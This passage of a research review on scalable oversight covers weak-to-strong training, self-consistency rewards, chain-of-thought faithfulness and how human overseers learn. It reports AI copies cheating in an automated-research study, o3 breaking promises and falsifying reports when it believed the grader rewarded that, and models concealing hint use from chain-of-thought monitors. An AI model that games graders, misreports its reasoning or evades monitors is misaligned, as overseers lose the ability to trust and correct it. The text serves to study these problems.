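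If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 55% has a PGR of −0.25. The measure depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling were 72%, the student that scores 70% would have a PGR of 0.83.

The students, which came from the GPT-4 family, almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of questions about text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as capable as the student, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. That task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

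The weak labels resemble inferior demonstrations, which should make a learner worse. They probably helped because the students had been trained on general text but not fine-tuned for the task. A teacher that is worse at the task can still show a student which task to do. Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows, rather than teach it new skills.

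### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited labels and enough training, a student would learn to reproduce its teacher exactly, mistakes included, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had trained on every label once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the text questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

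The students also agreed with their teachers too often. If a teacher is right on 60% of true-or-false questions, a perfect student would agree with it 60% of the time. A student that agrees more often must be copying some of the teacher's errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Students also did better when the errors were hard to imitate, and the researchers warn that errors that follow a simple rule are the most likely to be learned. This fits the suggestion, drawn from the human experiments, that errors with a common cause do more damage than unrelated slips.

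One remedy was to add a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the text questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or even did harm on some tasks, including some on which larger models do worse even when trained on correct labels. The remedy in effect relies on the student's own unchecked answers instead of the teacher's, so it should help only when the student's answers are better.

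Human teachers may also be easier to copy than the small models were. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

### AI researchers working on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI models find better ways for a strong student to learn from a weak teacher. Two human researchers first spent seven days testing four promising methods from earlier work. With a student of about 4 billion parameters and a teacher of about half a billion, their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) on a set of chat tasks was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days running their own experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

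That score may reflect a method that suited those particular questions, because a server told the copies the PGR of each idea they submitted. The student never saw the correct answers, but the copies used them indirectly to choose among methods. Anthropic then tried the two best methods on new kinds of task. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When Anthropic used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

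Some of the copies also cheated. On a coding task that asked whether a program was correct, one ran the program against tests and read off the result. On mathematics, another found that the student's most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student always pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified both.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their results support this for problems with a score that a computer can calculate. Without an answer key, nobody could have calculated the PGR, and the copies would have had no score to improve. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train models to judge less clear-cut work, but this study didn't test that.

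### Labels that fit each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together. Consider four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking a program's tests.

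The first two claims can't both be true, and neither can the last two, so there are four ways to mark one claim in each pair as true. The model estimates how likely each label is, given all the others. If the second claim is true, a model trained on a lot of human writing will rate the fourth as likely to be true as well.

The method gives each set of labels D a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I(D)$$

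Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the weight of the first part. The sum is about −0.4 if the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9, and about −2.8 if it gives each 0.5. With α at its usual starting value of 50, that difference comes to over 100 points, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two. The method therefore also looks for contradictions and fixes them directly.

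It begins with about eight random labels, adds others one at a time and can change earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished set. The table shows the percentage of new questions that models from the Llama 3 family answered correctly after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels that fit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
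| Marking solutions to grade-school maths problems | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting claims based on common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the model learned to do that task better than human teachers could have shown it. The advantage over human labels in choosing replies is less impressive than it looks, because each training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. The model therefore predicted what people generally prefer better than a single crowdworker's labels did.

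Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, perhaps because human labels are more accurate where answers are clearly right or wrong.

The method fails when the model hasn't learned what people want. The researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing. Consistency can't reveal an arbitrary preference, so the method would also fail for any human value that a model hasn't learned from its training text.

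The labels can also fit together merely because they are identical, which makes them easy to predict from each other. When the researchers removed the check for contradictions on the task of choosing replies, the model almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the successes to the model's general training on text, which supplies the missing supervision by making some sets of labels more natural to the model than others. Explaining similarly leads people to favour whatever fits their existing beliefs. The parallel is an inference, but it suggests that in both cases coherence helps only as much as the prior beliefs are accurate.

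### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The trick that Anthropic disqualified is also a training method. A model attempts a problem several times, a program finds the most common answer, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that reached it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare this method with related ones that reward a model for being confident. They argue that all of these methods strengthen what the model already prefers and add no new knowledge.

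Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. Seven fail to multiply the 2 by 5 and reach x = 3, five correctly reach x = 7, and the other four reach four different answers. If the most common answer, 3, is treated as correct, the scoring rule that DeepSeek used for R1 gives each attempt that reached 3 about +1.1 and every other attempt, including the correct ones, about −0.9. The model is then more likely to answer 3 in the next round, so 3 wins the vote by a larger margin.

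A rising average can hide this. Imagine a test on which every question has two possible answers. The model answers correctly in 60% of its attempts on three quarters of the questions, and in 20% of its attempts on the rest, so its average is 50%. If training continues until the model always gives the answer it initially gave most often, its average rises to 75%. But it now always gets the last quarter of the questions wrong, when it used to get them right 20% of the time.

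Experiments have found much the same dynamic. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) reports that even a slight early lead for a wrong answer can grow over later rounds, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, which is a bad sign for using the method on problems beyond human skill.

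With longer training, overall performance can collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues found that every method they tested improved the model at first and then made it worse. The timing of the decline depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and less on the training setup.

Training on more problems can make collapse more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier results in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to exploit the reward. The paper attributes this to habits that affect every answer, such as a favourite number or a particular format. Every problem reinforces these habits at once, while what the model learns about a single problem is reinforced only by that problem. Removing the shared part of the training signal prevented collapse, and restoring it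 brought the collapse back.

This is fairly close to the case of the student whose 20 mistakes all come from one misunderstanding about brackets. It may also explain why wrong votes don't always do harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have something in common. If they don't, their effects on the model should largely cancel out. He, Zuo and colleagues report that, on small sets of problems, training avoided collapse and improved reasoning even when the initial majority answers were wrong.

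### Learning from reasons for wrong answers

Majority voting also trains a model on explanations for wrong answers, because the reward applies to the whole attempt. When x = 3 wins the vote, training strengthens both the mistaken bracket step and the final line. These experiments don't separate the effect of training on the reasoning from the effect of training on the answer, so they can't show whether the reasoning makes the error harder to remove.

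The Countdown experiment comes closer to testing the third prediction because it included training on a model's unchecked revisions. This training helped, though less than training on only the correct revisions. But the experiment didn't measure whether the model became more likely to repeat its original mistakes.

Errors with a common cause are not always worse than random ones. Wen and colleagues compared their labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and models given the second set as examples in a prompt did substantially worse. One possible reason is that the model would have made most of the errors in the first set anyway, so they did no further damage, while random errors contradicted what it had already learned. If so, errors with a common cause can look harmless on a test of accuracy and still be the hardest to correct later, though no one has tested this.

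### Judging research proposals

TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, is one of the few tests of a task with no answer key. AI models must choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

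Even these researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs for which a confident researcher had given scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

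The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one reaching 60%. Luck may not fully explain this score, because Fable 5 scored 60% when it reasoned at length but only 48% when it reasoned briefly.

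Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE. Doing well on the general tests therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of judgement that TASTE measures.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Seeing examples of researchers' preferences improved some models' scores, but their written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. People explaining examples can also settle on a pattern that fits most of them but isn't the real reason.

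A low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement. The labels record what a few researchers prefer, and nobody knows which of the proposals would lead to useful results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a model with worse judgement.

### Do unchecked answers entrench errors?

Experiments on AI models partly support the third prediction, that explaining unchecked answers strengthens a learner's errors as readily as its knowledge. When a model's most common answer is wrong, rewarding agreement with it makes the error more frequent and can eliminate correct attempts. But "as readily" is too strong, because on many tasks models are right more often than not and their mistakes are scattered. Training on unchecked answers then does more good than harm, at least for a while. A more accurate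 prediction would be that such training strengthens whatever the learner already favours, including both its knowledge and its most common errors.

The most reliable way to reduce the damage is to use a check that is independent of the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that an outside tool confirms. He, Zuo and colleagues found early signs that when an answer is easier to check than to find, rewards based on checking it can keep improving a model without collapse. Training on fewer problems and stopping early also help, though it is hard to know when to stop without correct answers.

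Letting a model revise its earlier answers may help too. Wen and colleagues' method still worked fairly well when all eight starting labels were wrong, because it could correct them as it added others. When it started with a full set of the model's own first guesses, it often got stuck with poor labels.

Other safeguards still rely on a model's judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the vote, before a wrong majority becomes established. It warns that such methods reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. *When Models Judge Themselves* adds an unchanging copy of a model as a judge, which makes training more stable but fails when the judge makes the same mistake as the model in training.

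No tool can check a research plan, and there is no easy way to confirm that it is right. Models that choose between proposals little better than chance would make poor judges for training other models. Until they improve, human judgement is the main independent check on research plans, and the researchers in TASTE agreed with each other reliably only after they had discussed their reasons and excluded the close cases.

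## Whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

When nobody can check a model's answer directly, an overseer may have little to go on except the model's explanation. How useful that explanation is depends on what it does. An explanation can help its author learn, persuade a reader, or report the process that produced the answer, and it can do any one of these without the others.

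Suppose developers show a model the equation 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 and its solution, x = 7, then ask for the reasoning. The model multiplies out the bracket, collects the terms and arrives at 7. Every line is correct, so a reader has good reason to accept the answer. Training on the explanation may also help the model solve similar equations, as it did in ExPO. But the explanation doesn't show how the model got 7, which it read in the prompt.

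When a reader can't check each step of a model's explanation, it matters whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. It hardly matters in algebra, since a valid derivation is valid however its author found the answer. But if a model recommends a research proposal because the user seemed to like it, and then writes three paragraphs about sample sizes, the overseer gets an argument for the recommendation without learning why the model made it.

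### What people say about their own choices

People's explanations can also be useful even when they are inaccurate. The students in Chi's studies learned even though some of their self-explanations were wrong. However, they were explaining a text rather than their own behaviour.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence on how well people explain their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

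Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment often guessed the same causes that participants reported. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying general theories about what influences people, not by observing their own thinking. Such theories can be right, so a person's report can be accurate even if they have no special insight into their own thinking.

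A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than explaining an answer afterwards, because the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. The human evidence is therefore a reason to test models' explanations, but it can't tell us how accurate they are.

### Writing towards a known answer

A model that has seen the answer can choose each step of its explanation because it leads to that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, giving an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would produce 4.

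An answer can influence a model's reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* measures this influence by comparing how uncertain a model is about each next token when it is shown the answer and when it is not. Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in its reasoning but increased the answer's influence on token choice, so a reader checking only for answer words would have thought the reasoning had become more independent.

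Reasoning written this way also expresses less doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 mathematics problems. The model used 183 of these words per answer when it worked without help, and 9 after it had seen a full solution that included the reasoning. The answers were also much shorter, but the rate of such words still fell from 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

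The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written unaided and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME, the first copy 51.0%, and the second 20.2%. The second copy had learned to write confidently without having the solution that had justified the confidence. An overseer would also lose the expressions of doubt that show where to look for mistakes, though that is an inference.

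Seeing an answer doesn't always have this effect. When Kim and colleagues showed the model only the final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning behind it, it still used 160 words expressing doubt per answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* separates the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being told to argue for it. Qwen3-8B scored 95.1% on a mathematics test after training on reasoning it had written without seeing the answer, and 78.9% after training on reasoning it had written with the answer and an instruction to reach it. It scored about 94% when the reasoning was written with the answer visible but neutral instructions, so most of the drop came from the instruction to reach the answer.

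A model might also learn to answer without always relying on its written steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained tiny models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. A typical example goes from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 to 96. In some of the training examples, they replaced the intermediate result, here 18, with a random number but kept the final answer correct.

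When few training examples had such errors, the models used the middle step. If someone changed the 18 to 50, a model would answer 31. When errors were common, the models learned to ignore the step and would still answer 96. Answer-conditioned text could teach the same habit if it often contains bad steps followed by a correct answer, but Wang and colleagues didn't train on such text.

None of these experiments directly tests whether training on answer-conditioned explanations makes a model's later explanations less truthful about how it reached its answers. They measure accuracy, style or the use of a written step. Such training also strengthens the habit of stating the answer early, which might even help an overseer see that the conclusion came first. A direct test would train one copy of a model on answer-conditioned reasoning and another on reasoning written without the answer, then compare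 how often each copy's explanations mention a hint it used.

### How often the reasoning leaves out the cause

*CRoS* (2026) describes one way to measure such admissions. Researchers take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They then calculate the share of switches to that answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports rates of about 25% and 39% for older reasoning models.

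*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) reported tests of eleven models. All of them followed simple hints, often without saying so, but for most of the models this hidden use fell close to the background rate when using the hint required a calculation. For example, a hint might say that the correct option is the remainder when 17 × 3 is divided by 4, with A as 0 and B as 1. The model has to work out that the remainder is 3, which means D, and it usually does so in writing.

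These results suggest that an overseer is more likely to see a complicated hidden cause than a simple one. A preference for whatever the user seems to want takes no calculation, so the model has nothing to write down. More capable models may also be able to do longer calculations without writing them down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough, even when the model needs to write that reasoning out.

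The rate also depends on what counts as an admission. If a user says "I keep coming back to C", a model may note that the user mentioned C and then defend C on its merits. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* classifies this separately from reasoning that uses the remark as a reason to choose C. A test that counts both as admissions would make the reasoning look more informative than it is.

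The written steps may also make no difference to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with hints. The model gave the hinted answer 95% of the time with a hint and 37% without one. With the hint present, most of its reasoning contained no step that noticeably changed the chance of reaching the answer.

The accuracy of an answer doesn't show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached it, either. *RFEval* (2026) found cases in which a model reasoned consistently to a wrong answer, and others in which it corrected a mistake without mentioning it and gave the right answer. Ran and colleagues' physics models similarly gave better answers after training but became worse at stating when a formula applies.

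### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't teach models to report what drives their answers, developers could train them to do so. They first need to know the true cause, which they can find by experiment. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did this for three kinds of question: what an internal feature represents, such as names of cities; how the model's output would change if someone altered its internal activity; and whether removing a hint would change its answer, and to what.

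The researchers found the correct replies by analysing or rerunning the model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to give them. As a control, they trained a different model on the same replies. If a model has access to information about itself that other models lack, it should learn to explain itself better than the different model learns to explain it. The table shows how often explanations from two models with about 8 billion parameters were exactly right for two of the questions.

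| What the explanation predicts | Model being explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after a change to internal activity | Qwen3 | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Output after a change to internal activity | Llama 3.1 | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Answer without the hint | Qwen3 | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Answer without the hint | Llama 3.1 | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Llama and Qwen each explained changes to their own internal activity better than the other model did. Llama also described its own features better than Qwen did, and better than a Llama model about nine times as large. On hints, Qwen explained both models better than Llama did. Each model still explained its own behaviour better than the other's, which the paper treats as a weaker form of special access.

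Training doubled Qwen's share of exactly correct explanations from 30.2%, but did not improve Llama's. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change on only 0.4% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer changed on about half.

In September 2026, other researchers released a project that looked for causes of model behaviour that no one had planted. An AI agent searched a model's replies to real users for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts and reran the model until it found what caused it. For example, one model kept misreading the range of a simple function until the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

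The researchers used these cases to train some models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and others to write an open-ended explanation. In one version, a 397-billion-parameter model investigated itself, so any improvement couldn't come from copying a stronger investigator.

Learning to predict the effects of edits helped every model in every setting, including tests with hints, which the training hadn't used. Open-ended explanations clearly improved in only one case, when the largest model explained its answers to questions with hints. An overseer would most want open-ended explanations, because in them a model can name a cause nobody has thought to test.

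The researchers found no sign of special access. A Llama model trained on Qwen's behaviour predicted it as accurately as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. This result conflicts with the earlier finding on hints, and the researchers don't know why. It resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that outsiders could guess the causes people reported. If models lack special access, their explanations of themselves could still be accurate, but an overseer could get equally good explanations from another model.

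### Explanations written for the grader

When developers train a model to give explanations that overseers like, the overseers' approval mainly measures how persuasive the explanations are. The model might learn to satisfy whoever grades it, regardless of what its developers wanted. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

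In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders want honesty; in the other, the two preferences are swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

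In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete a coding task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's belief about the grader made a much larger difference later in training.

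The pattern also appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify reports, and more weakly in choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed little during training. So the late version had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

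The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original, which suggests that the method detects models that have learned to pursue reward.

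The models didn't always write about what they were doing. In separate tests, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases but reasoned about the grader in only 30–32%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one.

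Højmark and colleagues didn't reward explanations, so any claim about the effect of rewarding them is an inference. Suppose the model that was shown x = 7 can write either a neat derivation or "I took 7 from the prompt and checked that both sides equal 25". Overseers who reward clear mathematics will probably prefer the derivation, so training will make the accurate report less likely. A model that tracks its grader's preferences would quickly learn to write the derivation, and might give the accurate report only when it predicts that the grader wants candour.

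Persuasive reasoning can also make an overseer's judgement worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small AI monitor sometimes correctly rejected an answer when it saw only the answer, but approved it after reading the model's reasoning as well.

A safer approach would reward an explanation for correctly predicting what the model does next, whether or not an overseer likes the explanation. This could still fail if the model recognises the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the parties' preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict between them as a test and chose the users' preferred style.

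### When explanations are still good evidence

Explanations still have value despite these problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents several kinds of misleading reasoning but concludes that most responses are faithful and that reading them is still useful for monitoring. In the test with the broken promise, o3 often wrote openly in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader wanted, so someone reading it could have caught the deception.

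An admission is therefore stronger evidence than silence. If a model writes "this is a broken promise", an overseer has something to investigate, but a model may be thinking about a grader without mentioning it. Explanations are also useful when a reader can check the argument, as with a short proof.

To test how much a model's written reasoning matters, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes checking whether the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, complete, and necessary. If the model relies on the reasoning, changing an important step should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may have gone straight from the prompt to the answer, as Wang and colleagues' models did when they ignored the middle step.

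*Position* (2026) describes a test that an overseer could apply to tasks without an answer key. The overseer changes whatever was decisive according to the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the stated reason for preferring a research proposal is its larger sample, making the samples equal should weaken that preference. The overseer should also change things that the reasoning didn't mention. In TASTE, for example, the order of the proposals affected some models' judgements, so an explanation that discussed only the proposals' merits would have left out part of the cause.

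These tests only require running the model again, so nobody needs to know which proposal is better. An explanation gains support if it predicts the model's behaviour across many edits, but the tests can't rule out a cause that nobody has thought to change.

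## Human overseers as learners

An overseer testing a model's explanation has to think of things that might have influenced the answer, which takes some knowledge of the subject. When a model works beyond human skill, its overseer is partly a beginner, so the research on students suggests starting overseers on worked examples, prompting them to explain each one, and removing guidance as they improve. This is an inference, because most of those students were learning to do a task rather than to judge someone else's work.

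Overseers also differ from typical beginners. A mathematician reading an AI's proof may know the field thoroughly and lack only the new idea, so she would already know most of what a beginner's guide explains. Unlike a student studying a worked example, she can't assume the proof is correct.

### Producing an explanation or receiving one

An AI model can explain its work on request, so an overseer could read its reasons instead of working them out. The meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.55 for self-explanation suggests that she would learn less that way. Six of its 69 comparisons, with 573 participants, tested self-explanation against ready-made explanations of the same points. People who produced their own explanations did better, with an effect size of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.53).

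If explaining helped only by adding information missing from the material, a ready-made explanation should work just as well, and even better when learners would get the explanation wrong. The effect of explaining was 0.67 when the other group received nothing extra, so the added information may account for part of the benefit, though the figures for the two comparisons come from different studies. The evidence is also mixed, as an earlier meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl included six studies comparing self-explanation with ready-made explanations and found no advantage for either.

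In *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, Schworm and Renkl studied what happens when people can both write their own explanations and hear an expert's. They taught 80 student teachers how to design worked examples, using well and badly designed examples from geometry and physics. Some had to type answers to 13 questions about why one example was better than another. Some could click on a picture of an expert teacher to hear the answer. The table shows the averages for the four groups of 20.

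| Group | Test score (out of 34) | Own rating of what they learned (1 to 6) | Minutes of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.4 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Expert's explanations only | 22.8 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Questions only | 25.8 | 4.0 | 47 |
| Questions and expert's explanations | 23.9 | 3.8 | 50 |

The expert's explanations helped students who had no questions to answer, but students who had questions to answer scored lower when the explanations were available. They also wrote fewer comments, about 17 instead of 20. Schworm and Renkl conclude that the explanations reduced students' own effort and therefore their learning.

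The results support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The two-point drop from 25.8 to 23.9 could easily be due to chance in groups of 20. The evidence is stronger that the effect of the expert's explanations depended on whether students also had to explain. The students who answered questions also studied for much longer, although study time did not predict scores within any group.

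This task is closer to oversight than most classroom experiments, because students had to judge which of two pieces of work was better and explain why. If overseers behave the same way, a button that reveals the model's reasons could weaken their own analysis.

Some people may still need to be given explanations first. *Erstellung beispielbasierter Lehrmaterialien* (2005) reports a similar experiment with 48 future teachers, in which one group got only questions and another got supplied explanations followed by questions. Student teachers from a subject-focused programme learned most when they got the supplied explanations. An overseer who can't explain a proof at all may also need explanations before questions.

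Overseers could also write their own explanation first and then compare it with the model's. In 2012, Cho and Jonassen found that students studying causal diagrams in biology learned about as much from supplied explanations as from their own. They learned more when they had to compare the two. An overseer could also use disagreements between her explanation and the model's to decide where to look, though that use is an inference.

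### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand something until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes 2002 experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil showed this. They asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

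Trying to explain a piece of work before approving it seems like a simple safeguard for overseers. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's confidence that they understand other things. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the other five devices as well. Some of that could be a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time, so two further experiments added a group that copied out a text instead of explaining. The effect remained, and people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms.

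An overseer who fails to explain one step of a proof may trust her own judgment less on every step, including those she understood. This could make her more careful without helping her find any mistake in the proof.

Trying to explain something could also make an overseer defer to the model. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues told people what either economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. People who had just failed to explain something, even something unrelated like how a helicopter flies, moved further towards the economists' view than towards the public's. If overseers regard a model as the expert, trying to explain something could make them more likely to accept its errors. Nobody in these experiments was judging an AI's work, so this too is an inference.

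*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may confuse what they can look up with what they know. It also warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. The student teachers are a mild example, since those who only heard the expert's explanations rated their learning highest but scored three points lower than those who only answered questions.

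### What people have learned from machines

Researchers have also tested whether people can learn skills that a machine worked out for itself. An early experiment, reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), found both benefit and harm. The researchers used a program that learned noughts and crosses as a set of logical rules. They disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources so that people couldn't rely on experience, then translated the rules into words and pictures.

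All participants practised on nine positions and saw which move was correct, and half also saw the program's explanation. The main analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group. The program's short rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. People who saw this rule explained did better on new positions of this kind than those who saw only the correct moves (p = 0.028).

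The rule for winning in three moves is harder to follow. The player has to make exactly one threat, which the opponent must block, and foresee that the two-move rule will then apply. People who were shown an explanation of this rule got worse at such positions (p = 0.005), and nobody in either group could describe the strategy well afterwards. Ai and colleagues conclude that a machine's explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and using it is easier than working out the task unaided.

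The evidence for this is modest. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the main analysis left out 32 of the 90 people because they started out unusually good or bad at the game. The result still fits the finding that students who know very little about a topic may be unable to use help. A correct explanation could leave an overseer worse off than no explanation if it is too complicated to apply.

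One remedy is to teach the parts in a sensible order. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort did better at sorting than those who learned in the opposite order. Some also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones.

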